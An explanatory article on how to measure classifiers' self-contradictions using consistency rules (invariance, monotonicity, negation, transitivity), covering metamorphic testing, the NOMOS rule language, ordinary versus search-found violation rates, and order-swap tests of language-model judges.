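# How often classifiers contradict themselves on ordinary inputs and on inputs found by search

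## What it means for a classifier's decisions to contradict each other

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels or decisions. Examples include spam filters and programs that recommend whether a court should release a defendant on bail. Two of a classifier's decisions contradict each other when they cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, for a yes-or-no bail decision on a 23-year-old man charged with felony child negligence, who had one earlier conviction and no juvenile record. The model answered no. When they changed only the number of earlier convictions to two, it answered yes.

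We can see that this pair contains a mistake without knowing whether the man should get bail. The usual way of measuring a classifier, however, requires the correct answers. Developers collect examples with recorded correct labels, train the model on most of them and keep the rest as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the classifier gets right, so 940 correct answers out of 1,000 is 94%. It predicts accuracy on new inputs only to the extent that they come from the same source as the test set. Statisticians call that source the input distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often. For a bail classifier, it would be the defendants who actually pass through some court system, with their actual mix of ages, charges and records. A kind of defendant who almost never appears there has almost no effect on test accuracy, however badly the classifier performs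 on such defendants.

Bail is also a task where labels are hard to obtain. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody observes whether he would have offended if released. People who agree on all the facts of a case still disagree about the right decision.

### Why one violation proves an error

A consistency rule gets around the missing labels by linking the correct answers to one another. Fluri and colleagues write such a rule as a pair $(P, Q)$, where $P$ is a condition on inputs, $Q$ is a condition on answers, and people can check both. The rule is true if, whenever some inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ satisfy $P$, their correct answers $y_1, y_2, \dots$ satisfy $Q$. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on $x$. The model is consistent with the rule when this implication is true of every group of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that one could give it:

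$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

A violation is a set of inputs for which $P$ holds but $Q$ fails on the model's outputs. In the bail case, $P(x_1, x_2)$ is "$x_2$ is the same defendant as $x_1$ with a worse criminal record", and $Q(y_1, y_2)$ is "if $y_1$ is a refusal, $y_2$ is not a release".

Suppose both of the model's decisions were right, so that $f(x_1) = y_1$ and $f(x_2) = y_2$. Since $P$ holds for the two descriptions, $Q$ holds for the correct answers, so it would also hold for the model's answers. But $Q$ does not hold for the model's answers, so at least one decision is wrong. This argument doesn't depend on knowing $y_1$ or $y_2$, so the tester never has to supply a label.

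The argument does not tell the tester which decision to correct. Three possibilities remain:

- The man should stay in jail on either record, and the release is the error.
- He should go free on either record, and the refusal is the error.
- He should go free with one conviction and stay in jail with two, and the model has both cases backwards.

The rule excludes only the fourth combination, which the model produced. Choosing among the other three requires further information, such as a judge's opinion of one of the two cases.

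The framework assumes that a correct answer exists even where nobody knows it. One might doubt this for bail, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. Under any standard for granting bail, strict or lenient, that never rewards an extra crime, at least one of the model's two decisions is wrong. Both versions depend on the rule being true. If a second conviction could properly count in a defendant's favour, $P$ would no longer guarantee $Q$, and the pair would not prove that the model had made a mistake. The tester therefore needs to be sure of one general statement instead of labelling each case, which is often, though not always, easier.

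A single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but consistency is a claim about all inputs, and even a proof of it would not show that the model is correct. For example, a classifier that denies bail to everyone never violates the bail rule. Real models can also be consistently wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang and Gondara, 2026) tested models from two leading families on several variants of each question from four financial data sets and scored how well the answers agreed. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had an agreement score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so a check for contradictions would not catch them.

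### Misclassifications, adversarial examples and random answers

An ordinary misclassification involves one input and its label, so the tester knows exactly which decision is wrong once somebody has provided the label. Every violation contains at least one misclassification, but a misclassified input may well satisfy every rule the tester has thought of, so violations give only a lower bound on the number of errors. That bound can be smaller than the number of violations. If ten violating pairs share the same original defendant, one wrong decision about him could account for all ten.

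An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to change the model's output, such as a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. This fits the $(P, Q)$ form, with $P$ as "$x_2$ is a barely altered copy of $x_1$" and $Q$ as "the answers are the same". It is one kind of violation of an invariance rule, which says that a change that does not affect the correct answer must not change the decision. Many violations are of other kinds. In the bail pair, the extra conviction should affect the decision, but it moved the decision in the wrong direction. In chess, rotating the board by 90 degrees moves nearly every piece, but it does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling. The word "adversarial" also implies that someone sought out the input, while a violation can turn up in a random draw.

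Many language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. Such a model breaks the simplest rule, that identical inputs have identical correct answers, and Fluri and colleagues call it self-inconsistent. At least one of its answers is wrong, as in any other violation, but the cause is harder to identify. A refusal followed by a release might mean that the second conviction pushed the output the wrong way, or only that the second draw came out differently. In the latter case, the tester could have got a release from the original description by asking again.

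Repeating a question word for word helps to separate contradictions caused by chance from those caused by rephrasing. In a forecasting experiment, Fluri and colleagues compared four phrasings of a question with four word-for-word repeats of it, and counted a violation as strong when two of the probabilities differed by more than 0.2. The repeats gave strong violations in 6% of the tests and the rephrasings in around 30%, so chance could explain about a fifth of the violations found by rephrasing. The researchers add, reasonably, that a model which often contradicts itself by chance alone is unfit for high-stakes use anyway. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter procedure for multiple-choice questions, in which the model is asked up to ten times and treated as sure of its answer only if at least nine replies agree, though an answer that passes this test can still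 be wrong.

### From software testing to answers that nobody can grade

The idea predates its use on trained models. In software testing, an oracle is a way to check a program's output. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues describe the oracle problem as arising when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources. A labelled test set is an oracle only for the examples in it.

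Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the correct output. Testers usually set aside a test that reveals no error, but Chen and colleagues proposed building new tests from it. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the route it returns is the shortest. But one can run the program again with the start and destination swapped, and the distance must be the same. One can also pick a point on the returned route and run the program on the two legs separately, and the two distances must add up to the original one. Chen and colleagues give a short program with a fault in the line that updates distances, and show that extra runs of these kinds expose it.

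Work on computer security arrived at much the same structure. A traditional safety property of a program states that some bad thing never happens, and a single run can show that it has happened. Breaking other requirements takes a pair of runs. For example, to prevent leaks of secret information, a system may have to ensure that two runs that look alike at the start to a user without clearance continue to look alike to that user. Clarkson and Schneider coined the word "hyperproperties" in 2008 for requirements on sets of runs, as Finkbeiner (2025) recounts in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. The fuller version of their work, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), defines a $k$-safety property as one whose bad thing never involves more than $k$ runs, generalising a two-run notion from Terauchi and Aiken. It also proves that any $k$-safety property of a system is equivalent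 to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. For a classifier, one can therefore feed $x_1$ and $x_2$ to two copies of the model and treat the result as one larger program with one output, which matters when trying to prove that no violation exists.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, joined the two traditions and applied them to trained models. For a bank's credit model, "A person with no income should not get a loan" is a 1-safety property, since one run can refute it. "If the bank refuses a person a loan and the person's income then falls, the bank should still refuse" is a 2-safety property, since refuting it takes two runs. They point out that popular tests of robustness (small changes to an image should not change its label) and of fairness (changing a defendant's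 race should not change the predicted risk) also check 2-safety properties. One of their rules, for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft, takes twenty runs to check because it compares the wins in ten games from one starting position with the wins in ten games from an easier one.

In most of this work, correct answers existed but were expensive to collect. Fluri and colleagues studied tasks where people cannot produce them at all. The best chess programs play far better than any human, so no human can mark a single evaluation of a position as right or wrong, but even a beginner can see that swapping the colours and mirroring the board gives an equivalent position. Similarly, a forecast about 2035 cannot be checked until 2035. But a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whatever happens in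 the tournament. Because these models output numbers, testers usually allow a tolerance in $Q$ for small gaps. The logic is otherwise the same as for the bail decision.

### The ordinary and the searched violation rate

Once a tester has a rule, two quite different numbers could describe how often the model breaks it.

The ordinary violation rate is the share of randomly drawn test cases that break the rule. The tester draws inputs from the data that the classifier is meant for, or makes simple variants of them (such as a real defendant with one conviction added), and counts the violations. In the bail experiment the rate was 5%, counting moves from a refusal to "undecided" as violations. Because the draw is random, the ordinary rate estimates the chance that the next case drawn in the same way will break the rule, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

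The searched violation rate is the share of starting cases for which a search finds a violation within a stated budget of model queries or computing time. For each case, the search tries one variant after another until it finds a violation or uses up the budget. The rate therefore measures how often this procedure can find a violation near a starting case, and gives little information about how common violations are.

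The two rates can be far apart. Suppose that 1% of the permitted variants of every case break the rule, and that the search draws variants at random. With one variant per case, the search is expected to find a violation in 1% of cases. With 100 variants per case the expected rate is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%, although the model and the density of its errors are the same throughout. A search that uses the model's earlier outputs to choose the next variant could reach the same rate with fewer variants.

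Measurements on real classifiers show the same dependence. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports three searches against one text classifier that uses the language model BERT. Each search rewords a text to try to change the classifier's label while keeping the meaning. The classifier labeled 84.24% of the original texts correctly.

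| Search | Average queries | Words changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | about 18 | 12.0% | 59.76% |
| BAE | about 63 | 13.7% | 36.49% |
| GAversary | about 133 | 20.7% | 19.51% |

The same classifier lost 29%, 57% or 77% of its correct answers, depending on the search. The searches differ in more than the number of queries they use. GAversary changed 50% more words than BAE, and its texts scored slightly lower on similarity to the originals. The correct label may therefore have changed for some of its texts, and those would not be violations. A high rate of violations found by search can reflect a weak classifier, a strong search, a large query budget or a loose definition of which variants the rule covers.

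For this reason, a comparison between classifiers has to use the same search and the same budget for each. *Can AI Detect Life?* (2026) does this with classifiers that judge whether a short piece of code can copy itself. Every search in its experiments gets 300 queries. The experiments first compare classifiers using one search procedure, then compare search procedures using one classifier.

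## Writing rules that correct decisions must obey

A tester needs consistency rules that the correct answers obey. Researchers have already written many. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct rules for language tasks alone. The most common kind requires two outputs to be equivalent, and the next most common requires them to differ.

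### Invariance and monotonicity

Invariance rules are the simplest family. One such rule is that a sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive or negative, should keep its label when a reviewer misspells a word. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested such a classifier on about 200 short reviews by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors and reordering words. In a review of a satire on fraternity life, changing "exceed" to "exced" moved the label from positive to negative. The first label seems wrong, since the reviewer was complaining that the film's ambitions exceeded the abilities behind it.

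A monotonicity rule lets the decision change, but in one direction only. It needs features (the recorded facts about a case) and decisions that have an order, such as incomes and loan sizes. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define a weak and a strong version. Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for a person's features and $f(x)$ for the decision. The model is weakly monotone in feature $i$ if, for every pair $x$ and $x'$,

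$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for every } j \ne i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

In words, raising one feature with all else equal never lowers the decision. Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate this with a small loan model that looks only at an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars, and the length of the applicant's current contract:

| Contract | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|
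| under 10 | under 30 | none |
| under 10 | 30 or more | high |
| 10 or more | under 50 | medium |
| 10 or more | 50 or more | high |

The model gets all five of its training examples right, and among those five people a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. But it gives a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9, and a medium loan to the same applicant with a contract of 10. The model therefore breaks the weak rule for contracts, even though its training data obey the rule.

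The strong version drops the condition that the other features stay the same. If a model is strongly monotone in income, a person earning \$40,000 with heavy debts must get at least as large a loan as a person earning \$39,000 with none. The model must also ignore everything except income. Two applicants with equal incomes must get equal loans, because each earns at least as much as the other and so must get at least as large a loan. Few tasks suit such a rule, though deciding whether somebody is old enough to vote would be one. Sharma and Wehrheim note that in most of the literature, "monotonicity" means the weak version.

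They also define monotonicity for a group of features. In the weak group version, several features may rise together while the rest stay fixed. For a classifier that predicts whether a person earns at least \$50,000, their group was age, weekly working hours, capital gains and education.

Some one-directional rules do not concern a single feature. Christakis and colleagues added the complaints from one hotel review to the negative section of another and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. They also required a model that labels a blurred image of a digit correctly to label the sharp image correctly. Checking the blur rule takes the correct label, so the rule lacks the main advantage of consistency rules, but a violation shows that the decision on the sharp image is wrong.

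### Negation, symmetry, transitivity and implication

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which LLaMA-2 70B, a language model from Meta, broke this rule by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. If a model gives probabilities, its probabilities for a statement and its negation must add up to one. For example, a model that gives a 10% chance that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 must give a 90% chance that they will hold half or fewer.

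A similar check works for questions without a yes-or-no answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests, among other criteria, whether a model's answers to a question and its negation mean the same thing. If a model names the platypus both as a mammal that lays eggs and as a mammal that does not, at least one of its answers is wrong.

Symmetry and transitivity rules apply when the input is a pair. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, wrote such rules for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Contradiction is symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. Entailment is not symmetric. "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", but the reverse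 does not hold, because he could be traveling by car.

Their transitivity rule applies to three sentences, such as the two above and "John is having lunch in Berlin", all assumed to describe the same moment. Being on the train entails traveling to Berlin, which contradicts having lunch there, so being on the train must also contradict having lunch there. One of the models Li and colleagues tried broke the rule on these three sentences.

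In general, call the sentences $A$, $B$ and $C$. The classifier labels three pairs, $(A,B)$, $(B,C)$ and $(A,C)$, with three possible labels each, which makes 27 combinations. The definitions of the labels rule out six of them:

- If $A$ entails $B$ and $B$ entails $C$, then $A$ entails $C$. This excludes two combinations.
- If $A$ entails $B$ and $B$ contradicts $C$, then $A$ contradicts $C$. This excludes two more.
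- If $A$ is neutral towards $B$ and $B$ entails $C$, then $A$ does not contradict $C$. This excludes one.
- If $A$ is neutral towards $B$ and $B$ contradicts $C$, then $A$ does not entail $C$. This excludes one.

The third line is the least obvious. If $A$ contradicted $C$, it would also contradict $B$, since $B$ cannot be true without $C$. The pair $(A,B)$ would then not be neutral.

All of these rules are implications in the $(P,Q)$ sense, but testers also write implications between different questions, as with the World Cup and its group stage. For example, Cho and colleagues list two rules for classifiers that detect false or misleading news. If at least one of two texts is false, the joined text is false. If a false text is split into parts, at least one part must be false. The joining rule is safer than the splitting rule, because two accurate statements can mislead when placed together.

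### A rule written out in NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues designed NOMOS (Greek for "law"), a small language for writing rules that a program can turn into tests. Their main example concerns classifiers trained on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records, to rate a person's risk of reoffending as low (0), medium (1) or high (2). According to the rule, if the number of felonies rises, the predicted risk should not fall. With more descriptive variable names than in the original, the rule looks like this:

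```
input person;
var felonies := getFeat(person, 1);
var more := felonies + randInt(1, 10);
var worse := setFeat(person, 1, more);
requires more <= 20;
output risk1;
output risk2;
{
  risk1 = predict(person)
  risk2 = predict(worse)
}
ensures risk1 <= risk2;
```

1. The `input` line draws a person at random. In the experiments on criminal records, the draws came from the test set.
2. The first `var` line looks up feature 1 of that person, the number of felonies.
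3. The second `var` line adds a random whole number from 1 to 10.
4. The third `var` line makes a copy of the person with the higher number and everything else unchanged, so this is a weak monotonicity rule.
5. The `requires` line keeps only cases where the new number is at most 20.
6. The two `output` lines name the decisions that the rule compares.
7. The lines between braces are ordinary Python code that runs the model on both people.
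8. The `ensures` line states the conclusion, that the second risk is at least as high as the first.

Everything up to and including the `requires` line describes the condition $P$, and the `ensures` line is $Q$. NOMOS generates a Python script from this text that repeats the steps until it has run a set number of tests. If the script draws a person with 15 felonies and adds 8, the total of 23 fails the `requires` line, so the script discards the case and draws again without counting it as a test. A person who already has 20 felonies can never pass, so this rule never tests the model on a change to such a person's record.

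The Python section can run the model any number of times, which makes the language flexible. In the spacecraft rule, it gives the easier and harder games in each pair the same random seed (the number that fixes all of a game's chance events), so luck cannot make the easier game harder.

For criminal records and loans, Christakis and colleagues tested each rule in both directions. For example, they tested both "more felonies must not lower the risk" and "fewer felonies must not raise it". These rules are logically equivalent, because any pair of people that breaks one also breaks the other when swapped. But the first test adds felonies to a real person's record, and the second removes them. Both kinds of classifier trained on the criminal records broke the rule when the script added felonies, and neither did when it removed them. This is probably because removing felonies gives a record much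 like others in the data, whereas adding up to ten gives one that the model rarely or never saw in training. Testing only one direction can therefore miss the violations.

### Hard rules and soft rules

Hard rules, unlike soft rules, have no exceptions. Fluri and colleagues mostly use hard rules, which they describe as favouring soundness over completeness. A test is sound if every error it reports is real, and complete if it misses no errors. Hard rules make a test sound, but fewer rules hold without exception, so a tester who uses only hard rules will find fewer errors.

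The felony rule above concerns a prediction of fact, the risk of reoffending, so it could have exceptions. Fluri and colleagues point out that past some number of crimes, one more could conceivably lower the true risk, though they think this unlikely. This might happen if, for example, the authorities supervise the most frequent offenders more closely. A model that predicted a lower risk for such a person would then be right, and the test would wrongly count the prediction as an error.

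To avoid this, Fluri and colleagues asked whether a defendant should be released on bail, instead of asking whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, as earlier studies of people and language models had done. The bail question is about what a court ought to do, and they regard granting bail because of an additional or more serious crime as plainly unfair and illogical, whatever the statistics on reoffending. They also asked the original question and found similar contradictions, but those count as errors only if one assumes that the risk of reoffending rises with the criminal record.

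This choice gives a firmer rule for pairs of defendants. But no later event can show whether a bail decision was correct, so researchers lose the partial check on accuracy that data on reoffending provide.

Whether a rule is hard can also depend on the form of the output. Cho and colleagues give the example of replacing "great" with "superb" in "The movie was great". If the classifier can only answer "positive" or "negative", the label should stay the same. If it scores how positive the text is, the score may correctly go up. Other rules in their catalogue are soft under any interpretation. One requires that replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark make the sentiment stronger.

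A soft rule can be mistaken for a hard one when its exceptions are hidden. The income group from Sharma and Wehrheim includes age, but many people earn less after they retire. One of the loan rules that Christakis and colleagues tested is that asking for more credit should not make a person more likely to receive it. This rule can have exceptions too, because their data record the instalments as a percentage of the applicant's disposable income. If a test raises the amount but leaves that percentage and the repayment period alone, any increase in the instalments implies a higher income. The bank might reasonably prefer the richer applicant, even with the bigger loan. "All else equal" covers only what the data record, and a fixed percentage can imply a change in something they leave out.

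Soft rules are still worth using. Fluri and colleagues expect that as models improve and errors become rarer, testers may have to relax soundness and have people or trusted models check the violations they find. Unlike violations of a hard rule, violations of a soft rule are cases to check rather than certain errors.

### Changes that break the rule

A rule can be true and still produce a false alarm, because the program that makes the variants does not always do what the rule describes. This problem hardly arises in arithmetic, where testing that $x^2 = (-x)^2$ only requires the program to flip a sign. But Cho and colleagues observe that "replace a word with a synonym" is more like a guideline, which many programs could carry out in different ways, some of them badly.

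They examined 967 violations by hand, drawn from 36 rules, and judged 62% to be real errors. They drew equal numbers for each combination of model, task and rule, so the proportion of real errors among all violations may differ. False alarms most often came from changes that altered the text too much for a rule that requires the same answer, or too little for a rule that requires a different one. One misspelling test changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a reader might well not understand the result.

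Errors in paraphrases are harder to spot. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo reword single facts in human rights cases, told it to keep exactly the same information, and then checked the results by hand. In their printed sample, one of three rewordings changes land "in another village" to land "in another town". This probably makes no difference to a court, but an equally small change to a date or a sum of money could. Later checks can catch such errors, but rejecting a bad paraphrase before running the model on it takes less compute.

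Negation is particularly hard to automate. Karanam and Bhargav inserted "not" by template and found that the classifier changed its label in 28.5% of cases. It should change the label whenever the meaning is reversed. But one of their negated sentences reads "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which does not clearly reverse the original meaning, so the 28.5% reflects the template's failures as well as the classifier's. They also list this sentence as a sample violation, although its label changed from negative to positive, as their rule requires.

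A rule about a table of features avoids problems of wording, but the changed row may describe a person who could not exist. Without the `requires` line, the felony rule could produce a person with 30 felonies. A limit of 20 ignores age, so it still allows an 18-year-old with 20 felonies. NOMOS enforces all `requires` lines together, so a tester could add one that ties the number of felonies to age. Features can also depend on one another by definition. One COMPAS rule changes a person into a recidivist, and another changes a person into a violent recidivist. If a test changed only the violent feature for someone not marked as a recidivist, it would describe a violent recidivist who is not a recidivist. No risk score is correct for such a person, so a violation there proves nothing about the model's decisions on real people.

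### Rules that a model obeys trivially

A model can obey a rule about a feature by ignoring that feature. Christakis and colleagues tested 22 rules on models trained on criminal records and loan applications, and found no violations of six. Four of those six concerned features that almost never affected the models' output. Two were about whether a person is a recidivist, and two were about the size of loan instalments relative to income. Obeying these four rules is therefore no evidence that the models would weigh recidivism or instalments sensibly. For the other two rules, about removing felonies and removing the mark of violent recidivism, the researchers think the training data were enough to make the models comply.

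A tester can detect this by counting how often the change affects the output at all, in either direction. If it rarely does, the rule has tested very little.

The same thing happens when a rule's condition refers to a label that the model seldom gives. A classifier that never answers "contradiction" cannot break the symmetry rule for contradictions. Li and colleagues therefore calculate two rates. The global rate is the share of all test cases that break the rule. The conditional rate is the share among cases where the condition holds, which here means that the model answered "contradiction" for at least one order of the sentences. For a BERT model trained on two standard data sets, the global rate was 18.1% and the conditional rate 59.6%. Dividing the first by the second shows that the condition held for only about 30% of the sentence pairs. The other 70% obeyed the rule without testing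 it, which makes the global rate much lower than the conditional rate.

### Setting a threshold for scores

When a model outputs a score, the tester has to choose how large a gap to tolerate. The usual way is to define a number that is 0 for perfect consistency and grows with the size of the contradiction, and then to set a threshold for it. For negation, Fluri and colleagues use

$$|\Pr(A) - (1 - \Pr(\text{not } A))|.$$

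If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, the violation is $|0.60 - (1 - 0.55)| = 0.15$. This pair would not count as a strong violation under their threshold of 0.2, but it would under a threshold of 0.1.

The choice of rule can greatly change the number of contradictions found. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that scores positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). They compared its scores before and after rotating or mirroring boards without pawns, and before and after playing its recommended move.

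| Difference in score | Rotated or mirrored boards | After the recommended move |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| above 0.1 | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| above 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| above 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

At the lowest threshold, Leela seems to break the two rules about equally often. At 0.1 it breaks the rule for rotated boards more than twice as often as the other. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't change the correct score, but playing a move can, because it brings the end of the game nearer and removes some uncertainty. Fluri and colleagues put this effect at around $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of moves left, counting each player's moves separately. With 20 moves left, that is about 0.05, so some of the 19.5% may not be errors. A threshold should be higher than the largest difference that a perfect model could show.

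A threshold that is too lenient can hide definite errors, which is easy to miss when the formula is complicated. For quantities that can only go one way over time, such as the men's 100-metre record, Fluri and colleagues asked for forecasts for five different years. They measured the violation as $(1 - \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the right order and −1 if they are in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a model forecasts record times of 9.54, 9.56, 9.58, 9.52 and 9.50 seconds. The record gets slower twice, which is impossible. But $\rho$ is 0.6, so the violation is exactly 0.2 and does not count as strong. The rule has no legitimate exceptions, so it needs no tolerance. A tester could count every forecast sequence that goes the wrong way at any point, though many of the extra violations might come from the model's random variation.

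Another option is to count only changes in the final decision. The decision is what matters to the person affected, but whether it changes depends heavily on where the score started. With a cut-off of 0.5, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the decision, while a move from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. When Fluri and colleagues reworded a randomly chosen fact in human rights cases, their classifier changed its decision only when its original prediction had been close to 50%.

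If no theory gives the right tolerance, the tester can set it from examples. Cho and colleagues needed to decide whether two free-text answers meant the same thing, and used a language model to score their similarity. They started from a threshold of 0.6, examined a preliminary set of output pairs by hand, and then chose thresholds that kept 75% of the true violations. This gave 0.8 for rules that require the same answer and 0.4 for rules that require a different one. They accepted missing a quarter of the true violations to get fewer false alarms, which is a trade-off between soundness and completeness. Even so, 31% of the remaining false alarms in question answering arose because the similarity score failed to match two ways of saying that the answer is unknown.

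It is best to fix the threshold before counting and to report the count at several thresholds. Otherwise, one can choose the threshold that gives the most striking result. This applies even to classifiers with few possible answers. The 5% rate in the bail experiment came from 78 of 1,560 cases, most of which involved the answer "undecided". Only 10 cases, or 0.6%, switched directly between yes and no.

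## Measuring violations on ordinary inputs

Language models now often act as judges that read two answers to a question and decide which is better. Such a judge is a classifier with two labels. The order of the answers doesn't change which one is better, so the judge should prefer the same answer when the two swap places. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this invariance on fifteen language-model judges. It used two public datasets that record which answer in each pair is better: 1,500 pairs came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench, which has harder questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

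### The procedure

Their experiment contains the steps that any measurement of an ordinary violation rate needs:

1. Draw cases at random from data that resemble the classifier's real work, usually from its test set.
2. Build one or more variants of each case according to the rule. Here the only variant is the same pair in the opposite order.
3. Run the model on every case and variant with the same settings.
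4. Count the cases whose decisions break the rule, and count separately the cases for which the model gave no usable answer.
5. Divide the violations by the number of usable cases, and report an interval around the result.

Step 4 can change the result a lot. Qwen3.6 27B, an open model, often failed to return a valid verdict on JudgeBench. It gave two valid verdicts for 263 of the 350 pairs and changed its verdict on 8.0% of those. Counting every failure as a change gives 30.9% of all pairs. A missing verdict is not a contradiction, so the violation rate is 8.0%. But this rate covers only the pairs with two valid verdicts, which may be easier than the rest.

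The interval in step 5 shows how far the result could be off because of the luck of the draw. Suppose that $k$ of $n$ independently drawn cases break the rule, and write $\hat p = k/n$. Many textbooks give the 95% interval as $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, but this works badly when violations are rare. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, changed 3 of its 350 verdicts on JudgeBench, and the textbook formula gives an interval from −0.1% to 1.8%. A formula from the statistician Edwin Wilson avoids negative rates:

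$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 3 out of 350 it gives 0.3% to 2.5%.

### Current models as judges

The table shows eight of the fifteen judges. "Changed" is the share of pairs with two valid verdicts for which the judge preferred a different answer after the swap. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text.

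| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | Changed | JudgeBench accuracy | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 1.3% | 93.1% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 2.1% | 87.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 2.3% | 93.1% | 3.1% |
| JEV 1.13 | 92.5% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1% | 4.4% | 76.0% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 4.6% | 90.9% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 5.4% | 88.9% | 8.7% |
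| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 8.7% | 64.0% | 28.3% |

GPT-6 Astra, JEV and GPT-5.4 are equally accurate on RewardBench, but GPT-6 Astra is very likely more consistent than the other two. The Wilson intervals for their violation rates are 0.9% to 2.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 2.9% to 4.8% for JEV and 3.7% to 5.8% for GPT-5.4. The gap between JEV and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

The rule assumes that one answer is better. If two answers are equally good, neither verdict is wrong and a change is a false alarm. If one is better and the verdict changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so a judge's first verdict on such pairs should be right about half the time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges' first verdicts on JudgeBench agreed with the recorded answer on 47–51% of the pairs where the verdict changed and on 60–69% of the others.

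Measuring only how often a judge prefers the answer shown first can miss most of the violations. On JudgeBench, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, contradicted itself on 84 of 337 pairs (24.9%), choosing the first answer in both orders for 36 pairs and the second in both orders for 48. Because these two groups nearly cancel, it chose the first answer 48.2% of the time overall, which is close to an even split.

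Judges also differ in the probabilities they state for verdicts they later contradict. All 23 of GPT-6 Astra's changed verdicts, over both collections, had a stated probability below 0.9 in the original order. For Qwen3.5 27B, 131 of 187 had a probability of 0.9 or more. Sending every verdict below 0.9 to a person would catch all of GPT-6 Astra's contradictions in this test but miss most of Qwen's.

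Recent models are much better at ignoring the order of answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026 on the same 439 pairs. Swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for the older judges and at most 6% for the newer ones, beyond the changes that occur when a judge gets an identical prompt twice. They also tested eight models which, like JEV, return only probabilities. All eight were clearly sensitive to the order, even though every prompt told the judge to ignore it. Swapping the answers changed 8% of verdicts for JEV and 24% for the worst model.

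This progress does not extend to every rule. Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone for CALM, an earlier benchmark for judges. The newer judges reacted to the tone as strongly as the older ones. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical probability-only model fell from 99% to 42%. But "tone does not matter" is a soft rule here, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite may damage. Some of the changed verdicts could therefore be correct.

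Results for other rules are also mixed:

- **Rewording.** *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered consistently in 86.6% of 350 groups of reworded logic questions, and GPT-5.4-mini in 60.3%. GPT-5.4 managed only 50% on nested negations. The questions came from templates, so the rates may differ for questions that people actually ask.
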